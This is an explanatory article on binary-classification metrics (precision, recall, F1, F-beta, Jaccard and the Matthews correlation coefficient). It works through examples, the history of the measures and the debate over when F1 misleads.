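# Precision, recall and the F1 score: when they mislead, and what to use instead

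## What precision, recall and F1 measure

Precision, recall and the F1 score measure how well a system sorts cases into two classes. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the class of interest. Recall is the share of that class that the system flagged. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. All three come from research on document search and are now widely used in machine learning. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) estimated in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* that about a tenth of the papers accepted that year at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, use or refer to F1.

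Binary classification sorts items into two classes. The positive class is the one the system is meant to find, and the negative class is everything else. The positive class can be something bad, such as tumours or fraudulent payments. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing mathematics written in the proof language Lean, counts misaligned samples as positives and aligned ones as negatives.

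Suppose the makers of a filter for harmful messages test it on 1,000 messages that human reviewers have labelled, 100 of which are harmful. The harmful messages are the positives, and the share of positives in a test set is its prevalence, which here is 0.10.

### Scores, thresholds and the four counts

A filter of this kind usually decides in two steps, which *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) describes. A classifier first computes a score for each case, often an estimate of the probability that the case is positive. It then flags the case if the score is above a threshold and lets it pass otherwise. Whoever runs the filter can move the threshold without retraining the classifier.

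An operator could instead flag the messages with the top 12% of scores. This works for a fixed batch, but whether a message is flagged then depends on the other messages in the batch, whereas with a fixed threshold it depends only on the message's own score. In a stream of unknown length, there is no complete ranking from which to take the top 12%.

Once the threshold is in place, every message in the test set falls into one of four cells. The table of these counts is the confusion matrix. For the filter it looks like this:

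| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 false positives (FP) | 860 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The false positives are false alarms, and the false negatives are misses. The true negatives are correct rejections, which are harmless messages that the filter rightly left alone. Much of the argument over F1 concerns these true negatives.

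### What each measure divides by what

Recall, also called sensitivity, is TP/(TP + FN). The filter caught 80 of 100 harmful messages, so its recall is 0.80. Precision is TP/(TP + FP). Of the 120 messages the filter flagged, 80 were harmful, so its precision is 0.667. Christen and colleagues point out that both can be read as estimated probabilities. Recall estimates the chance that a harmful message gets flagged, and precision estimates the chance that a flagged message is harmful. The test set fixes recall's denominator at 100 harmful messages, whereas precision's denominator depends on how many messages the filter flags.

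Specificity and the false positive rate describe how the filter handles harmless messages, the negatives. Specificity is the share that the filter correctly passed, TN/(TN + FP), which is 860 of 900, or 0.956. The false positive rate is the share that it wrongly flagged, FP/(FP + TN), which is 40 of 900, or 0.044.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, which here is (TP + TN)/1,000, or 0.94. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that never flags anything would score 0.90. When positives are rarer, accuracy can even rank such a filter above a useful one. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) built a test set of 10,000 cases with only 100 positives. A rule that always answered "negative" reached an accuracy of 0.990, while a screening model that found 80 of the 100 positives reached 0.949.

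Another of their examples is almost identical to the message filter, with the same 80 hits and 20 misses but 90 false alarms instead of 40. Recall is still 0.80. The 50 extra false alarms lower specificity only from 0.956 to 0.900, because there are 900 negatives, but they lower precision from 0.667 to 0.471, because there are only 170 flags. A moderator who has to read every flagged message would notice the drop in precision far more than the drop in specificity.

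### How F1 combines precision and recall

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R): take the reciprocal of each, average the reciprocals, and turn the result back over. In terms of the counts,

1/P = (TP + FP)/TP and 1/R = (TP + FN)/TP.

The average of these two is (2TP + FP + FN)/(2TP), so

F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

For the filter this is 160/220, or 0.727.

The F1 formula doesn't include TN, because neither precision nor recall does. Suppose the makers add 9,000 easy, harmless messages to the test and the filter passes them all. Accuracy rises to 0.994 and specificity to 0.996, but F1 is still 0.727. Baygin and colleagues ran the same check with 90 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. As they raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000, accuracy rose from 0.818 to 0.998 while F1 stayed at 0.900.

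F1 therefore depends on which class is called "positive". If harmless messages were the positive class, the 860 correct rejections would become true positives and F1 would be 1,720/1,780, or 0.966, even though the filter made the same 60 mistakes. An F1 value is close to meaningless without a stated positive class, so Baygin and colleagues ask authors to state it every time.

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays low when either precision or recall is low. For this filter the choice hardly matters, since the harmonic mean of 0.667 and 0.80 is 0.727 and the ordinary average is 0.733. It matters when the two values are far apart. A filter that flags all 1,000 messages has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.55, which is high for a filter that treats every message the same, while the harmonic mean is 0.182. A filter that flags only one message, correctly, has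 a precision of 1, a recall of 0.01 and an F1 of 0.020.

A small rearrangement of the formula accounts for this:

F1 = lower value × (2 × higher value)/(lower value + higher value).

The multiplier on the right is at least 1 and less than 2, so F1 is always less than twice the lower of precision and recall, however high the other is. For the filter that flags everything, F1 is one eleventh of the way from precision to recall. Christen and colleagues say that the smaller value dominates the measure, and note that reporting the minimum of the two would be a more extreme measure of the same type.

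### Giving recall and precision different weights

F1 treats precision and recall alike. The general form, F-beta, has a parameter β that shifts the balance:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R) = (1 + β²)TP/((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

The Fβ score equals precision at β = 0 and approaches recall as β grows. For the message filter, β = 2 gives 0.769, closer to the recall of 0.80, and β = 0.5 gives 0.690, closer to the precision of 0.667.

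F-beta goes back to *Evaluation*, a textbook chapter on grading search systems (Van Rijsbergen, 1979), which uses one minus F-beta. The measure was meant for a user who "attaches ß times as much importance to recall as precision". Importance here means the ratio of recall to precision at which the user would give up a little of one for an equal gain in the other. Under F-beta, that ratio is β. (The chapter prints the ratio as precision over recall, but differentiating the formula gives recall over precision.) With β = 2, for example, the user is indifferent between equal small gains in recall and precision when recall is 0.80 and precision is 0.40.

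Setting β = 2 in the Fβ score favors recall more strongly than "twice as important" suggests. When precision and recall are equal, a small gain in recall raises the score β² times as much as the same gain in precision, which is four times as much at β = 2. The same factor appears when the score is written in terms of counts, where each miss has β² times the weight of a false alarm in the denominator. Someone who picks β = 2 because misses seem about twice as bad as false alarms is probably giving misses more weight than they intended.

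### What happens when the threshold moves

All the figures for the message filter are for one threshold. If its operators lower the threshold, the filter still flags every message it flagged before and may flag more, so the number of true positives rises or stays the same. Because the total number of harmful messages is fixed at 100, recall also rises or stays the same.

Lowering the threshold can raise or lower precision, because both the numerator and the denominator can grow. *Precision-Recall*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains the two cases. If the threshold was too high, the newly flagged items may all be true positives, which raises precision. If it was about right or too low, the newly flagged items include false positives that lower precision.

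Suppose the lower threshold flags ten more messages, for 130 in all. If nine of the ten are harmful, precision rises to 89/130, or 0.685, and recall rises to 0.89. If only one is harmful, precision falls to 0.623, while recall rises to 0.81. If none are harmful, precision falls to 0.615 and recall stays at 0.80. Precision rises exactly when the share of harmful messages among the new flags is higher than the current precision, which is two thirds in this example.

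Precision and recall behave the same way as you go down a ranked list of search results one document at a time. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* (Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, 2008) describes the graph of precision against recall as saw-toothed, because a relevant document raises both measures while an irrelevant one lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged.

At the bottom of the range, the filter flags everything, so recall is 1, precision equals the prevalence, and F1 depends only on the prevalence. Christen and colleagues calculate that F1 is one third when a fifth of the cases are positive and two thirds when half are, so an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set may reflect no skill. At the top of the range, the filter flags nothing, so recall is 0 and precision is 0/0. Christen and colleagues set precision to 0 in this case for convenience, while Baygin and colleagues leave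 it undefined.

Between these extremes the trade can be steep. Baygin and colleagues took one set of simulated scores for 2,000 test cases, with a prevalence of 0.10, and applied five thresholds that they had chosen on separate data:

| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.568 | 0.780 | 0.963 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| 0.500 | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.603 | 0.695 |
| 0.415 | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.503 | 0.643 |
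| 0.353 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.435 | 0.591 |
| 0.280 | 0.950 | 0.807 | 0.353 | 0.515 |

Every row uses the same model. From the first row to the last, recall rises 17 points and precision falls by half, so a published F1 reflects the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the scores. The first row uses the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the separate data. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, recommends choosing the threshold this way as a pragmatic approach when the impact of the different errors is unknown.

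### Where the disagreements lie

The oldest disagreement about these measures is whether a score should depend on correct rejections, or true negatives, which precision, recall and F1 all ignore. In document search, there are so many irrelevant documents that specificity is close to 1 for every query, and Manning and colleagues report that the field saw little use in it. In a cancer test, however, the true negatives are healthy people who receive the right answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on AI models that grade the output of other models, calls the omission of true negatives "a fatal flaw" where both kinds of error affect the comparison. The same concern motivates the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts.

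People divide differently over whether a score should depend on prevalence, the proportion of cases that are positive. If the message filter keeps the same recall and false positive rate but only 10 messages in 1,000 are harmful, it catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 44 others, so its precision falls from 0.667 to 0.154. This drop can be seen as a fact about the filter's usefulness that a score should reflect, or as a fact about the test set that a score should cancel out.

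The people who bear the consequences could decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The decision could also be left to the analyst who picks β, or to the convention of setting β to 1.

These disputes reflect a doubt about whether anyone needs a single number. Van Rijsbergen records that researchers looked for one because they were dissatisfied with pairs of values that vary together in a loosely specified way. Any two filters can be ranked or tied on a single number. They often can't be on precision and recall together, because one filter may have higher precision and the other higher recall. Some critics of F1 would rather accept this than combine the two measures.

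## The case for F1 when only the positives matter

The case for F1 is strongest in document search, the field it comes from. Users notice irrelevant results, and they may find out later that the search engine missed something, but they don't care how many irrelevant documents it left out.

Suppose a collection holds a million documents, 100 of them relevant to a query. A search engine returns 100 documents, of which 60 are relevant:

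| | Returned | Not returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 40 | 999,860 | 999,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision and recall are both 0.60, so F1 is also 0.60. Accuracy is 99.992%, because the engine made only 80 mistakes in a million decisions. An engine that returned nothing would make 100 mistakes and score 99.99%. The accuracy of a useful engine and a broken one therefore differs by only 0.002 percentage points, while their F1 scores are 0.60 and 0.

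Accuracy can even rank the broken engine first, as it did with the screening model in the previous section. Compared with returning nothing, each relevant result removes one mistake and each irrelevant result adds one, so an engine has higher accuracy than the broken one only if more than half of its results are relevant. An engine that returned 100 results, 40 of them relevant, would score 99.988%, below the engine that returns nothing, although most searchers would rather have the 40 documents.

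If the collection gains irrelevant documents that the engine doesn't return, the searcher sees the same 100 results and F1 stays at 0.60. The message filter's F1 also stayed the same when its test gained harmless messages. Christen and colleagues, who criticise F1 on other grounds, agree that such documents should not change a search engine's score, and add that the number of irrelevant documents may be unknown.

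F1 still penalises irrelevant results. In a fixed collection, each additional correct rejection means one fewer false positive. If the engine dropped 10 of its 40 irrelevant results, its F1 would rise from 0.60 to 0.63. Powers (2015), in the strongly critical report *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, points out that this defence fails when there are no true positives. F1 is 0 whether an engine returns ten documents or ten thousand, if all of them are irrelevant.

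F1 is also hard to measure on a large collection, because recall depends on how many relevant documents exist, including those nobody has found. According to Powers, assessors in the early years of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, dealt with this by judging only the documents that at least one participating system had returned. If a later system found a relevant document that all the earlier ones had missed, the document counted as a mistake and lowered that system's precision.

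### Tasks where nobody can count the negatives

People often say they prefer F1 when one class is rare. *F-measure versus accuracy* (2007), a post on a language-processing blog, argues that rarity is a reasonable rule of thumb but not the real reason. Its example is sorting pictures of people drinking soda. If the task is to tell Coke from Pepsi, accuracy is the natural measure, since neither drink is the obvious positive class. Accuracy still seems right for Coke against Diet Dr Pepper, even though Coke would be far more common. F1 becomes more attractive for Coke against anything else, even if Coke makes up 30% of the pictures. "Anything else" is an open class, and a commenter notes that it changes whenever a company launches a new drink.

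The post applies this to finding names in text. In the sentence "Bill Clinton used to be the president; now it's Bush", the names are "Bill Clinton" and "Bush". It is much less clear what the non-names are, since both "Clinton used" and "Bill the" could count. The ten words contain 55 stretches of one or more consecutive words, 53 of which are not names, so a program that finds no names has an accuracy of 96%. If the evaluator counts only stretches of up to three words, there are 27, and the same program has an accuracy of 93%. This limit doesn't affect F1, provided the program's answers stay within it.

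Object detection, in which a program draws boxes around things in a picture, has the same difficulty. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021) note in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* that true negatives are typically ill-defined there, so nobody can compute specificity. A score for tasks like these has to leave true negatives out.

### Van Rijsbergen's derivation

None of this explains why precision and recall should be combined with the harmonic mean. Van Rijsbergen gave two arguments for it in *Evaluation*. Both concern his effectiveness measure, E, which equals one minus F1 when precision and recall are weighted equally. Lower values of E are better.

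His simpler argument is about the overlap between the retrieved documents and the relevant ones. A perfect engine returns exactly the relevant documents, so one can measure failure by counting the documents in only one of the two sets. Dividing that count by the sum of the two sets' sizes gives E. In the million-document example, 80 documents are in only one set and the sizes add up to 200, so E is 0.40 and F1 is 0.60. Van Rijsbergen did not think this argument was enough to justify the measure.

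The longer argument uses the mathematical theory of measurement. A physicist can put two masses on a balance and see which is heavier. No comparable test shows whether a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.3 is better or worse than 0.5 with 0.5. Van Rijsbergen's answer was to postulate an ordering of such pairs and state the assumptions behind it, so that others could challenge them. He assumed that:

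- a user can compare any two pairs, and the comparisons are consistent: if the first pair is at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third;
- precision and recall contribute independently, so if one recall value is better than another at some level of precision, it is not worse at any other level, and the same holds with the roles reversed;
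- several more technical conditions hold, including a form of continuity.

Under these assumptions, precision and recall can each be put on a scale so that adding the two scaled values ranks the pairs correctly. The theorem does not determine the form of these scales.

Van Rijsbergen chose the scales for precision and recall by considering curves of equal effectiveness, each of which joins the precision-recall pairs that a user finds equally good. He assumed that a user might give up one unit of precision for one unit of recall, but would not make the same trade again. This assumption makes the curves bow towards the origin. Scales based on 1/P and 1/R produce curves of this shape, and they lead to E and hence to F1.

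Christen and colleagues reply that other scales produce the same shape. Taking logarithms of precision and recall instead of reciprocals gives the geometric mean, the square root of P × R. The table below shows the precision that an engine needs at each level of recall to be as good as the one in the example, under three kinds of average:

| Recall | Harmonic mean (F1) | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
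|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 1.00 | 0.429 | 0.360 | 0.200 |

Under F1, the first ten points of extra recall are worth 7.5 points of precision, and the last ten are worth only 2.1. Under the geometric mean, they are worth 8.6 and 4 points. Both measures fit Van Rijsbergen's assumption, but the ordinary average does not, because under it ten points of recall are always worth ten points of precision.

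The choice between the harmonic and geometric means can change which engine ranks higher. An engine with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.42 ranks behind the engine in the example by F1 (0.573) but ahead of it by geometric mean (0.615). Christen and colleagues conclude that the choice of the harmonic mean seems arbitrary.

Van Rijsbergen had already conceded much of this when he wrote that his framework does not lead to a unique measure. His derivation is a good argument for averages that reward balance between precision and recall, but it doesn't single out F1. Anyone who prefers the harmonic mean must therefore rely on the overlap argument or on convention.

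The derivation also starts from precision and recall, so it can't show that they are the right pair. Van Rijsbergen said the same analysis would work for recall and fallout, the search field's name for the false positive rate. He preferred precision for a separate, practical reason. In a large collection, fallout is roughly the number of irrelevant results divided by the number of documents. Every engine in a comparison searches the same documents, so only the number of irrelevant results differs, and precision already reflects that. This is a sound reason to leave out true negatives in search, but only if the collection is large and mostly irrelevant.

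Sebastiani later used the same style of argument against F1. *An Axiomatically Derived Measure for the Evaluation of Classification Algorithms* lists properties that a measure for classifiers should arguably have and shows that F1 lacks several of them. The two results don't contradict each other, because Van Rijsbergen chose his assumptions to suit people searching for documents.

### How F1 spread beyond search

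F1 spread beyond document search through the Message Understanding Conferences, where teams tested programs that read texts and filled in templates with the facts they found. In *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor (1992) proposed Van Rijsbergen's measure for the fourth conference and called it the F-measure. The name seems to have been an accident. Christen and colleagues quote a 2007 account by Sasaki, who had heard from David D. Lewis that someone mistook a different function F in Van Rijsbergen's book for the measure. Van Rijsbergen called the measure E and used F for a general rule for combining the two scales and, elsewhere, for fallout.

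Chinchor and Sundheim explain in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* that the organisers adopted F1 because researchers and programme managers needed one number for ranking systems. The organisers wanted a system with 50% recall and 50% precision to beat one with 20% recall and 80% precision, so that developers would improve both measures. F1 gives these systems 0.50 and 0.32, whereas the ordinary average is 0.50 for both.

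The conferences also had a problem with true negatives. Many slots in a template were supposed to stay blank, and a program could leave a slot blank either because it had interpreted the text correctly or because it had failed to interpret it at all. Immature programs left most of their blanks through such failures, so credit for correct blanks would have inflated their scores. Chinchor and Sundheim report that including this credit in the error rate they introduced for the fifth conference would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems on one MUC-4 test set. They left correct blanks out of the scores, but admitted that this might not seem reasonable to someone who wanted to use the programs. Their aim was to compare research systems fairly, which doesn't imply that a correct blank has no value.

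In 1993, at the fifth conference, the organisers demoted the F-measure to an unofficial score. Everyone had come to focus on it, and the organisers thought it was drawing attention away from precision and recall. The official measure became an error rate, which divided the number of wrong, missing and spurious answers by the total number counted, with each partly correct answer counting as half an error. The change did not affect the systems' ranking at that conference.

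The demotion did little to reduce the measure's use elsewhere. Esuli and Sebastiani (2010) called F1 a favourite measure for information extraction, the field of the Message Understanding Conferences. A few years later, Powers complained that it had become virtually impossible to publish in document search or language processing without F1.

Christen and colleagues tried to measure the growth by counting Google Scholar matches for each year from 1980 to 2021. Annual mentions of the F-measure under its various names rose about a hundredfold, and mentions of precision-recall rose more than a thousandfold. Much of this reflects the growth of publishing in general, so the F-measure's share of mentions among the measures they searched for is more informative. That share fell between 1980 and 2000, then rose, especially in the final decade. They left out one-word names such as "accuracy", which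 have too many other meanings, so the count can't show whether F1 displaced accuracy.

They also found that many papers gave no reason for using F1, or said only that others in the field used it. So F1's popularity is weak evidence that it suits the tasks people now use it for.

### Dice, Jaccard and image segmentation

Other fields arrived at the same formula by comparing sets. The Dice coefficient of two sets is twice the size of their overlap divided by the sum of their sizes. If one set holds every actual positive (TP + FN) and the other holds everything the system flagged (TP + FP), the coefficient is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which is F1.

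Biologists have used the coefficient to compare specimens by the characteristics they share. One can always list more characteristics that both specimens lack, so any count of shared absences is arbitrary and doesn't belong in the score. Christen and colleagues consider the formula better justified for comparing specimens than for grading classifiers.

The Jaccard index divides the overlap by the size of the two sets taken together, counting each member once: TP/(TP + FP + FN). For the search engine this is 60/140, or 0.429. Its relation to F1 is

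Jaccard = F1/(2 − F1).

A higher F1 always means a higher Jaccard index, so the two rank classifiers on the same test in the same order. The error rate from the fifth Message Understanding Conference would equal one minus the Jaccard index if every error were either a missing or a spurious answer.

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021), in *An interpretable transformation of the F-measure*, proposed reporting the Jaccard index under the name F-star. Unlike F1, F-star can be read as a probability. It is the share of cases the system got right among all those that are positive or that it flagged. In the search example, 140 documents are relevant or were returned, and 60 are both, so F-star is 60/140, or about 0.43. The paper also shows that F1/(2(1 − F1)) is the number of true positives per error, which here is 60/80, or 0.75.

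The Jaccard index has one mathematical advantage over F1. One minus the index behaves like a distance, in that going from one set to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. One minus F1 does not, as Powers shows with two single-document sets, {a} and {b}. Each is 1/3 away from the set {a, b}, so the route through {a, b} has length 2/3, but the direct distance between them is 1. This can cause problems for methods that group items by distance, but it doesn't affect which of two classifiers scores higher.

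Image segmentation uses both F1 and the Jaccard index. A program that outlines a tumour in a scan classifies each pixel as tumour or background. Reinke and colleagues note that researchers in this field call F1 the Dice similarity coefficient. The Jaccard index is called "intersection over union". Suppose a scan is 512 by 512 pixels, the tumour covers 400 pixels, and the program marks 400 pixels, 300 of them correctly. Dice is 0.75 and Jaccard is 0.60. Accuracy is 99.92%, against 99.85% for a program that marks nothing. Cropping the scan to 100 by 100 pixels around the tumour lowers accuracy to 98%. Dice and Jaccard stay the same, as a measure of the outline's quality should, because the crop doesn't make the outline better or worse.

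### The condition on which critics accept F1

Even F1's critics accept it when only one class matters, a use Powers calls "not unreasonable". Hand and colleagues give document search, fraud detection and data linkage (finding records of the same person in different databases) as examples. In fraud detection, there may be a huge number of legitimate transactions that nobody flagged, and in data linkage, almost no pairs of records match. They exclude medical diagnosis, where correct answers for healthy patients can matter too.

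F1 suits document search, an example Christen and colleagues use, because correct classifications of negatives are irrelevant there, so adding more of them should leave the score unchanged. Christen and colleagues word the condition differently. Before using F1, they ask whether there is clear evidence that incorrect classifications of one class are irrelevant to the problem. Taken literally, this condition is too strict, because a false positive is an incorrect classification of a negative, F1 counts it, and searchers do mind irrelevant results.

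A task can meet this condition for one person and not for another. Adding 9,000 harmless messages to the message filter's test, all of which it let through, left its F1 unchanged. A moderator who reviews the flagged messages has the same 120 to read either way and could reasonably want the same score. But for someone sending a harmless message, the chance of being flagged drops from 4.4% to 0.4%.

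## The case for the Matthews correlation coefficient

Outside document search, people who use classifiers often care about the true negatives, the cases that the system correctly leaves alone. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (Yao and Shepperd, 2020) gives the example of software testing, where classifiers predict which components of a program contain defects so that testers can concentrate on those. Each component that the classifier correctly marks as sound saves the project money, because the team can test it less. Unlike the irrelevant pages that a web search leaves out, these true negatives are a large part of the reason for making predictions.

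F1 also changes when you swap the positive and negative classes, as it did for the message filter. This hardly matters in search, because nobody would make the irrelevant documents the positive class. It matters more when a laboratory tests whether bacteria resist an antibiotic, since a doctor may need to rely on either result.

Many critics of F1 recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It uses all four counts in the confusion matrix, and its value is the same whichever class is labelled positive.

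### How the coefficient works

MCC is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones. Suppose the 1,000 messages from the filter's test are listed in a table, with one column showing 1 for each harmful message and 0 for each harmless one, and a second showing 1 for each message the filter flagged and 0 for the rest. The MCC is the correlation between the two columns. Statisticians call it the phi coefficient. Matthews used it in 1975 to compare the predicted and observed structure of a protein, and in 2000 Baldi and colleagues proposed it as a standard measure for machine learning.

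In terms of the counts,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

For the filter this is 68,000/97,488, or 0.698.

The numerator compares the filter with chance. The filter flagged 12% of all messages, so if it had picked them at random, it would have flagged about 12 of the 100 harmful ones. It flagged 80, which is 68 more, and multiplying 68 by the 1,000 messages gives the numerator, 68,000. The denominator scales the result so that a perfect classifier scores 1 and a classifier that is wrong about every case scores −1. Random flagging scores 0 on average. Swapping the class labels exchanges TP with TN and FP with FN, which leaves the formula unchanged.

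The F1 score of random predictions changes with the share of positives in the data. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports scores for random predictions on data with 1% to 99% positives. The average F1 was below 0.1 when 5% of cases were positive and about 0.70 when nearly all were. MCC stayed at its chance level throughout. The paper rescales MCC to run from 0 to 1, as some other researchers do, which puts chance at 0.5. A reader unaware of the rescaling could easily mistake 0.5 for a decent score.

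A second way of writing the formula leads to the advocates' main mathematical argument. It uses precision, recall, specificity and the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative (860 of 880 for the filter, or 0.977). Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, write MCC as

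√(product of the four rates) − √(product of one minus each rate).

For the filter this is 0.706 − 0.008. Since no rate is above 1, the product of the four can't exceed the lowest of them, so when MCC is positive, each rate is at least MCC squared. An MCC of 0.9 guarantees that all four are at least 0.81, whereas a high F1 guarantees only high precision and high recall. At an MCC of 0.5, though, one of the rates could be as low as about 0.25.

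### High F1 scores for poor classifiers

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue for MCC with six invented medical examples. The first, case A1, has 100 people, 91 of whom are sick:

| | Classified as sick | Classified as healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 90 (TP) | 1 (FN) | 91 |
| Healthy | 9 (FP) | 0 (TN) | 9 |
| Total | 99 | 1 | 100 |

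F1 is 180/190, or 0.95, and accuracy is 0.90. MCC is −9/285, or −0.03. The classifier called every healthy person sick, and the only person it called healthy was sick, so an MCC near zero seems right.

According to the paper's text, the classifier recognised one of the nine healthy people, but the matrix shows none. This small error makes a large difference to MCC, which would be 0.20 if one healthy person had been recognised. F1 would still be 0.95.

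An F1 of 0.95 looks excellent to a reader who doesn't know what a useless classifier would score on the same people. In case A1, calling all 100 of them sick gives an F1 of 0.953, slightly more than the classifier's 0.947. So F1 also ranks this classifier below one that ignores its input, as a careful reader could discover. MCC's practical advantage is that its chance level is always 0, so the reader doesn't have to work out a baseline.

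Case A1 also treats the common class as positive. If "healthy" were the positive class, F1 would be 0. Chicco and Jurman consider F1 misleading in two of the six examples: A1, and a case where half the people are sick, F1 is 0.66 and MCC is 0.07. Calling everyone sick would give a higher F1 in that case too, at 0.67. In the two examples where only about a tenth of the people are sick, F1 is 0.17 and 0.29, too low to be mistaken for good results. The examples therefore show that F1 can make a classifier look better than it is when positives are common, but they don't show this for rare positives, the situation in which people usually choose F1.

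Yao and Shepperd's examples come closer to that situation. The first two differ only in the number of true negatives:

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 components | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 components | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

In the project with 20 components, half of all components are defective and so are half of the flagged ones, so a flagged component is no more likely to be defective than any other. In the project with 100 components, only a tenth are defective, but half of the flagged ones are. A team that tests only the flagged components finds half the defects by testing a tenth of the components. Both projects have the same precision and recall, so F1 is 0.50 for both.

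This comparison is between two test sets. Within a single test set, each extra true negative means one fewer false positive, and F1 does count false positives, but the two measures can still disagree because they weigh the counts differently. Yao and Shepperd's third example again has 20 components, with 6 true positives, 7 false positives, 4 false negatives and 3 true negatives. F1 is 0.52, but MCC is −0.10, which is worse than chance. Suppose a more cautious classifier, tested on the same components, had 4 true positives, 1 false positive, 6 false negatives and 9 true negatives. Its F1 would be almost the same, at 0.53, but its MCC would be 0.35. Most project managers would probably not consider the two classifiers equal, because the cautious one finds two fewer defects but is wrong about 7 components instead of 11, and four of its five flags are correct.

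Chicco and Jurman computed F1 and the MCC for all 21,084,251 possible confusion matrices with 500 cases to see how far the two scores can diverge. When F1 is 0.9, the MCC can be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. Their count gives equal weight to every matrix, including many that no real classifier would produce, so it shows how much the scores can disagree but not how often they do.

### What happens as true negatives accumulate

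The disagreement shrinks when there are very many true negatives. To see why, divide the numerator and the denominator of MCC by TN:

MCC = (TP − FP × FN/TN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(1 + FP/TN)(1 + FN/TN)).

If TN grows while the other three counts stay the same, every fraction with TN underneath shrinks towards 0. What remains is

TP/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)) = √(P × R),

the geometric mean of precision and recall. Here is the message filter with different numbers of true negatives and its other three counts unchanged:

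| True negatives | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.258 | 0.727 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.727 |
| 100 | 0.507 | 0.727 |
| 860 | 0.698 | 0.727 |
| 9,860 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Limit | 0.730 | 0.727 |

Most of the change happens early, because the terms that vanish, FP/TN and FN/TN, are already small once true negatives greatly outnumber the errors. With 860 true negatives and 60 errors, the filter's MCC is within 0.04 of the limit.

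In the million-document example, MCC and F1 are both 0.60. Choosing between them in document search therefore means choosing between the geometric and harmonic means of precision and recall. The choice can still change a ranking when precision and recall are far apart. The objection about true negatives applies to tests in which correct rejections don't vastly outnumber the errors, such as many medical and software datasets, rather than to document search.

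Crall (2023) proved this limit in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, with object detection in mind, and later added a proof checked by the program Lean. Chicco and Jurman had already stated the limit in 2020, and ecologists, who use the same correlation to measure how often two species occur together, knew it under other names. In an example from a text Crall quotes, a comparison of two meadow flowers shouldn't change because someone adds sites in swamps and cities, where neither grows. In object detection, nobody can count the true negatives, and the limit gives a version of MCC that doesn't need them. Crall explores the relationship without recommending that researchers score detectors this way.

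### The advocates' later claims

Chicco and Jurman's 2020 paper recommends MCC over accuracy and F1 to "all scientific communities". Their 2021 paper with Tötsch also recommends MCC over balanced accuracy and two related measures. It argues that MCC is the better choice if positives and negatives matter equally, and if finding the members of each class matters as much as making reliable predictions. F1 can be more relevant if positives matter more, but the paper still advises readers to use MCC by default.

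Chicco and Jurman (2023) then challenged another popular measure in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. The ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It measures how well the classifier ranks cases across all thresholds, while MCC measures the quality of its decisions at one threshold.

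A tutorial in *PLOS Computational Biology* on predicting antibiotic resistance from bacterial genomes recommended accuracy, precision, recall and F1. In December 2025, Chicco and Jurman objected in the same journal, in *Comment on "Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance"*. They want students to avoid accuracy and F1, and to report MCC along with precision, recall, specificity and negative predictive value.

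One of the comment's examples has 90 true positives, 5 false positives, 4 false negatives and 1 true negative, which gives an F1 of 0.95 and an MCC of 0.135. (The comment's text describes 95 positives, all predicted correctly, and 5 negatives, but the counts give 94 positives, 4 of which the classifier missed, and 6 negatives.) As in case A1, labeling everything positive would have scored a higher F1, 0.97.

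Moctezuma Tan, Orcales and Pennings replied to the comment on their tutorial in September 2026. Their *Response to comment on "Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance"* says that the fair comparison is between MCC and macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. It uses the comment's smallest example, five bacterial samples with 3 true positives, 1 false negative, 1 false positive and no true negatives. F1 is 0.75 for the resistant class and 0 for the susceptible class, so macro F1 is 0.375. MCC is −0.25. Both scores are low, and neither changes if the two classes are swapped.

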